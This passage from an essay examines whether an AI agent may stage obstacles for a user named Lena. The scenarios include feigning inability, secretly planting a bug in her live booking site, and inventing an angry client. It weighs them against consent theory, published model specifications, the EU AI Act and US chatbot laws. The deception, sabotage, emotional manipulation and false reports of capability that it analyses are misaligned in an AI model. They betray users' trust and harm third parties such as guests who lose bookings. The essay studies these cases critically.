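If Lena types "I'm done with this, just fix it", the agent should fix the fault at once and tell her that it was staged. She may only be venting frustration a minute before she finds the fault, but stopping too early would only lose her a puzzle, and she can ask for another tomorrow, whereas carrying on against her wishes would trap her in something she has asked to leave. The agent shouldn't ask whether she is sure, since that would put pressure on her.

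A child can't give meaningful standing consent. A boy of eleven may say yes to surprises without any idea of what a bad one would be like, and he may not realise that he can tell a machine that seems grown-up to stop. The US exemption for benign deception covers only adults, and Cai and colleagues want restrictions to protect children. His parents can agree to harder sums on his behalf, as they do when they send him to school. It's much less clear that they can agree to an assistant that deceives him, because he is the one who would stop trusting it. An assistant for children can set only open challenges.

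Someone in crisis may have given valid consent before the crisis began. If Lena's father goes into hospital in August, her agreement from June still stands, but she gave it without this situation in mind. The agent should suspend the scheme at any sign of trouble, since a mistaken pause does her very little harm. But it won't see every sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people each get one staged obstacle a week, that 1% of them are in crisis that week, and that the system recognises nine in ten of those cases. It would still give an obstacle to 1,000 people in crisis every week. This is a strong reason to keep surprises off unless the user has recently confirmed them, and to keep them mild even then.

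Lena can't accept losses on other people's behalf, however her agreement is worded. Her guests, including the family who drove home, never agreed to anything, so the live site is excluded. Cai and colleagues mention a milder example, a productivity coach that watches its user's screen and sends a screenshot to his co-workers when he procrastinates. They point out that he consented and that the shaming has limits, but his co-workers seem to have been sent the screenshots without being asked.

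### Whether consent can carry the load

All this depends heavily on consent, and some legal scholars think the law already relies on it too much. Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue in *Disconsents* that US law has relied increasingly on consent over the past half-century, while people have come to doubt whether it serves its legal purpose. Consent is supposed to protect people because they usually know their own interests best. That assumption is weaker when one side has far more power or information, or when people make the predictable mistakes that behavioural economists have documented.

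Consent given to an assistant can have several of these weaknesses at once. Unlike Lena, the developer knows how often staged obstacles go wrong. If the agent already runs her email and calendar, refusing a new condition may mean moving much of her work to another service. The agent may also be the one asking for consent, and if it can choose a bug to suit her, it can also choose wording likely to persuade her.

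In 2012, Facebook changed the emotional content of 689,003 users' news feeds for a week to see whether this would affect what they posted. When the study appeared in 2014, the researchers cited as consent the data use policy that users accept when they open an account. The journal later published an expression of concern about whether users had really consented or been able to opt out. Hardly any of them could have known about the experiment. A developer who relied on the terms of service as consent to staged obstacles would have the same weak consent, with more at stake for each user.

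Levinson and Pozen consider consent indispensable in a legal order that values people's choices. But they argue that better consent rules will typically fail to protect vulnerable people unless the conditions behind consent also change. Their "crisis of consent" is partly a claim about falling public confidence, and they concede they know of no polling that tests it. Their argument about power and information doesn't depend on polls, though, and it applies to Lena.

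The force of her consent also depends on what she is consenting to. If consent is her only safeguard, she is unprotected when that consent is weak. Limiting the surprises to a working copy and to two hours, with a way to stop them that always works, would protect her even if she had clicked "agree" without reading. Her consent then only has to establish whether she wants the surprises at all, which she is well placed to know. Developers should set these limits themselves and not let users waive them.

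### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

The large developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. A developer could read this as encouraging Case D, reasoning that if Lena wants to become a better programmer, perhaps a model with good judgement would see that she needs to struggle.

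The new text rules out that reading. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about choices that are harder in the moment but serve a person's deeper commitments. The model may raise such considerations and help the user think about them, but it may not treat its forecast of what the user would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made." So the agent can tell Lena that she would learn more by finding the bug herself, but it can't go ahead on the assumption that she would thank it.

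Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and does, which rules out the pretence in C and the silence in D. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In D, Lena gets practice in acting for herself, but she understands less about her own site than before, and the agent has made the choice for her.

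An earlier version, which OpenAI (2025) published that October, had more detailed rules on some of these points. An assistant had to stay within a scope of action that it and the user both understood, even if a step outside it seemed to be in the user's best interest. Every scope had to include a time after which the assistant would stop until the user confirmed a new one. The assistant needed explicit authorisation for some activities, including deception. These rules are quite similar to the terms for Case F. Mowshowitz finds the chain of command, which ranks the company's, developers' and users' instructions, essentially unchanged in the new version. But the principle of controlling side effects is now a default that the user can explicitly override. This suggests that Lena could authorise a planted fault, though her vague "now and then" would hardly count as explicit.

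The user doesn't always get to decide whether an assistant withholds answers. In one of the examples from 2025, a developer has set up a maths tutor that gives only hints, and a ninth-grader tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wanted the model to keep giving hints. Case B is therefore acceptable in a product that a developer has built for teaching. A general assistant with no instruction to give only hints should normally give Lena the fix she requests.

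Another example suggests how an agent could keep a surprise without lying. A user asks whether the model's confidential instructions contain a certain word, and OpenAI wanted the model to decline to answer, since either "yes" or "no" would be wrong. Lena's agent could do the same when she asks whether it planted tonight's fault. But if it declined only when it had planted the fault, she would soon learn that declining meant yes. It would have to give the same reply every time she asked, for instance that it will tell her at ten o'clock, or immediately if she wants to stop. That preserves the puzzle without giving her a false belief about what the agent has done.

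Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is at least as strict about deception. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it works with, and this includes white lies. When it decides not to help fully, it should say so and not pass off a weaker effort as its best. It should also not sabotage tasks or secretly hold back effort on them. Case C does almost exactly what these rules forbid, and D is plainly sabotage. For E, the constitution warns against manipulating users through false urgency or by exploiting their emotions, and developers who build on Claude can't instruct it to do so against users' interests.

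Anthropic judges a user's reliance on Claude by whether the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve is in a different position. This is a reason to ask Lena whether she wants to learn. Under the company's constitution, Claude should also be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone we go back to because he adds value and not because we feel compelled to. An agent that planted bugs to bring Lena back for more sessions would fail that standard even if she enjoyed every session.

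Case F is the hard one for both companies. Anthropic does not count role-play that the user has set up as lying, so its honesty rules may allow a fault that Lena requested within limits she understood. This is an inference, since neither company's document discusses staged setbacks. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have answers too obvious to show the model what to do in difficult cases. F would be a better example than most. The documents also don't guarantee how the models will behave. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

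### The European ban on manipulative AI

The law closest to this subject is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions hold. The technique must aim to materially distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. And it must do so in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

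The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban don't bind the courts, but they show how the Commission reads the law. Harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and whether it is significant depends on factors such as its severity, its duration and the person's vulnerability. A company can break the rule without anyone intending to manipulate. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques during training, including by exploiting human feedback. A developer whose agent learned to stage obstacles because users rated the rescues highly could not defend itself by saying that it never asked for this behaviour.

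One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. The users suffer some discomfort and stress, but the Commission does not regard this as significant harm, because it is temporary and the benefits to their health outweigh it. A developer would certainly cite this example to defend an unpleasant evening that made Lena a better programmer.

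The table applies the conditions to Lena's cases. Its conclusions are inferences from the wording of the Act, not rulings.

| Case | Deceptive or manipulative technique? | A decision she wouldn't otherwise have made? | Significant harm as a result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: feigned inability | Yes | Probably, since she searches instead of insisting on the answer | Unlikely on an ordinary evening |
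| D: planted bug | Probably, through concealment | Probably, since she hunts for the bug instead of ordering its removal | Uncertain, because the bug itself does most of the damage |
| E: invented client | Yes | Yes, if she apologises or pays a refund | Possible, if the refund is large or the distress severe |
| F: agreed surprises | Arguable | Less clear, since she knew that surprises might come | As in D on the live site, and unlikely in a working copy |

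A law against manipulation fits D poorly, because most of the harm is damage the agent does directly by breaking the form. D may do more harm than E, since families actually lose rooms, and the Act does count harm to other people. But the Act requires the harm to come about through Lena's distorted decision, and the broken form would have caused the double booking even if she had been asleep. Only the extra hours she spends searching, when she could have told the agent to fix the form, result from her being deceived.

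Lena's consent would not automatically take F outside the ban, which has no general exception for people who agreed. The Act's preamble protects lawful medical practice, such as psychological treatment with the patient's explicit consent. Her agreement would still matter indirectly, because someone who has accepted surprises within clear limits is better able to make informed decisions when one arrives. For children, Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, again only where significant harm results or is likely.

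Case E might break a simpler rule, Article 50 of the Act, because Lena thinks she is writing to an angry human. The article, which was due to apply from August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative interface design, addictive features and unfair personalisation in consumer products. It scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must then agree on a text, so no developer has duties under the Act in December 2026. The Act could eventually matter more than Article 5 for difficulty tuned to keep people playing, since addictive design can be a problem long before anyone suffers significant harm. It may do little for Lena, because she uses her agent to run a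 guesthouse and consumer law mostly protects people acting outside their trade.

### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have concentrated on chatbots that act as friends or partners. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it isn't one. Operators also need a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

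An early version of the bill would have required operators to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use. Legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. The law as passed contains little about engineered challenge. A companion that picks a quarrel so that its user runs through the free messages doesn't obviously break the law, as long as the user knows that it is an AI. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, similarly requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion is not human.

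Neither law was written for coding agents. California's SB 243 excludes bots used only for purposes such as technical assistance, so C, D and F probably fall outside it. E would probably breach its disclosure rule if a companion app did it, because the user would believe a stranger had written to her.

General law may protect Lena better. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against business practices that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, and it has protected small businesses as well as households. A product that falsely reports that it can't find a bug seems to fit, since Lena might pay for another assistant because of that report. For Case D, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to damage a computer system intentionally and without authorisation by sending it code. Intent would be difficult to prove, because prosecutors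 would have to find it in a person at the company and not in the agent. If the behaviour emerged from training and nobody knew about it, Lena would more likely have to sue for breach of contract or negligence. In Case F, the company would argue that she had authorised the damage, and the court would have to examine what she agreed to.
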